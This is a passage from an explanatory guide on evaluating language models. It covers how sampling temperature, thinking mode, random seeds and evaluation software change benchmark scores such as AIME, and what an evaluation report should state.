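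"Recommended settings" is also too vague for a report. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommended different settings in two places.

Whether a model's thinking mode is on can matter even more than the sampling settings. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) used Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose standard prompt format leaves thinking off by default. In a first run with thinking off and a temperature of 0.6, none of 256 answers reached the length limit. With thinking on and a temperature of 1.0, 39% of answers to four easy mathematics problems reached a limit of 32,768 tokens, and some answers looped. Because the temperature also changed, these runs do not show how much of the difference came from thinking. The study therefore recorded both settings for every call.

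Current practice is mixed. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) varied its settings by model, using a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H, following their model cards, and 1.0 for Kimi-Linear. *ReFormBench* (2026), a test of how well models correct the format of their responses, ran three Qwen models at temperature zero with thinking on, including a Qwen3 thinking model for which Qwen recommends 0.6. The benchmark cut off looping responses at the length limit and scored them like any others, so its results may partly reflect how often the models loop. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) still describes temperature zero as the usual setting for reasoning tasks.

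### How seeds and settings change reported gains

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compiled the settings behind published AIME scores for 21 reasoning models. Five models were run at temperature zero and most of the others at 0.6 or 0.7, with between 1 and 64 responses per question. The evaluation software also differed. The s1.1 developers used lm-evaluation-harness at temperature zero, the OpenThinker developers used evalchemy at 0.7, and the Open-RS developers used lighteval at 0.6.

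The researchers ran nine models 20 times each to measure the effect of the seed, and they report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because a score based on independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a true standard deviation above 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. Even a standard deviation of 5 points makes a single run a poor basis for comparing two models.

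They then re-tested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows four that started from the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Each score is an average over ten seeds, followed by the standard deviation of a single run.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
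| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain. If Open-RS2's true lead on AIME 2024 is 2.6 points, comparing one run of each model would still show a lead of at least 10 points about one time in five. But variation between random seeds alone probably does not explain the original claim, because the developers used 32 responses per question. Measuring the starting score under different conditions could also have inflated the gain.

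The ranges in the table overlap even where the averages clearly differ, because the standard error of a ten-run average is only about a third of the standard deviation shown. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of 2.6, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain it. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning on R1 distillations brought no meaningful improvement, with DeepScaleR as the exception. They found clearer gains for base models. On MATH500, for example, a method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5%.

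Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed it by up to 8. Higher temperatures generally gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. The study's recommendation is to find the best temperature and top-p for each model and use them for every task. Choosing these settings on the test itself would inflate the score. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest of eleven average scores, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, would be about 2.4 points too high. An evaluator should therefore choose the settings on separate questions.

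Scores also differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, although chance variation between ten-run averages would explain perhaps 4 of those points. s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy, while the R1 distillation scored 26.6% with both. The s1.1-7B difference is four correct answers out of 90, which could be due to chance.

For small tests such as AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds and reporting the average and standard deviation. They also advise evaluators to use the model's own prompt format, allow long responses, and publish their code, prompts and outputs.

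### When to keep greedy decoding

Greedy decoding is still useful for comparing two versions of one model on short answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on a test of 1,000 questions a new version misses 30 that the old one got right and gets right 10 that the old one missed. The score falls by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.6. If each answer were instead a single random sample, two identical versions could disagree on a third of the questions by chance, assuming their success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The standard error of the difference would then be 1.8 points, and the same fall would be hard to distinguish from noise.

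Comparing two versions of a model with greedy decoding requires the same prompts, software, number format and hardware for both. The comparison can miss a large fall in the probability of a correct answer if that answer still ranks first. On long reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's experience with checkpoints suggests that greedy scores can be too unstable to compare even versions of one model.

*A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) used greedy decoding for its main comparison to make the results reproducible and avoid overstating its model's performance. In a separate check with 32 samples per question at a temperature of 0.6, both its model and the base model scored higher, mainly because they repeated themselves less. The greedy scores therefore understated how well both models usually do when sampled. A check like this can show whether an improvement depends on the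 decoding rule.

Greedy decoding is also useful for debugging. An engineer who corrects a prompt format or an answer-finding rule can run the same question again and see what changed, without random draws adding other differences. Reading one response would reveal a mistake like the missing reasoning in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. Greedy decoding also takes little compute as a first pass over a large test, provided the evaluator then samples responses before making claims about reliability, rare behaviour or what the model cannot do.

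### What to report, including when the temperature is locked

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement. An adequate description, with invented results, might read: "We ran Qwen3-8B with thinking on, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 and no presence penalty. We drew 16 responses to each of 500 questions. Average accuracy was 71%, with a 95% interval over questions of 68% to 74%. We limited responses to 32,768 tokens and counted the 3% that reached the limit as wrong." The report should also name the software, number format and hardware, and include the full prompt.

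Reporting the share of responses that reach the length limit helps readers interpret accuracy. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested a way to shorten Qwen3-32B's reasoning, using Qwen's recommended settings and three seeds per problem. They counted unfinished reasoning as wrong. Their method reduced the share of unfinished runs from 2.4% to 0.4%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Readers could not have learned from the accuracy alone that the model ran out of space less often.

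When a provider locks the temperature, the evaluator should say so and report the settings that remain adjustable. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini accepts neither temperature nor top-p and was run at high "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) lists GPT-5 at its default temperature of 1.0. The paper also notes that its comparisons include random variation from sampling because it kept only one story per condition.

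The report should also give the exact model version, the test dates and the service that handled the requests, since a provider can change its defaults and an intermediary can drop a setting. It should not describe the results as greedy or "temperature 0". The evaluator can still estimate average accuracy, pass@k and the rate of a rare behaviour at the provider's settings.

If the budget is small, varying the questions or prompts may be more useful than repeating them. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin of how reliably a test separates the things it measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. In that analysis, going from one repeat to 20 raised reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. Repeats are still needed to estimate how often a model gives a rare response to a particular prompt.
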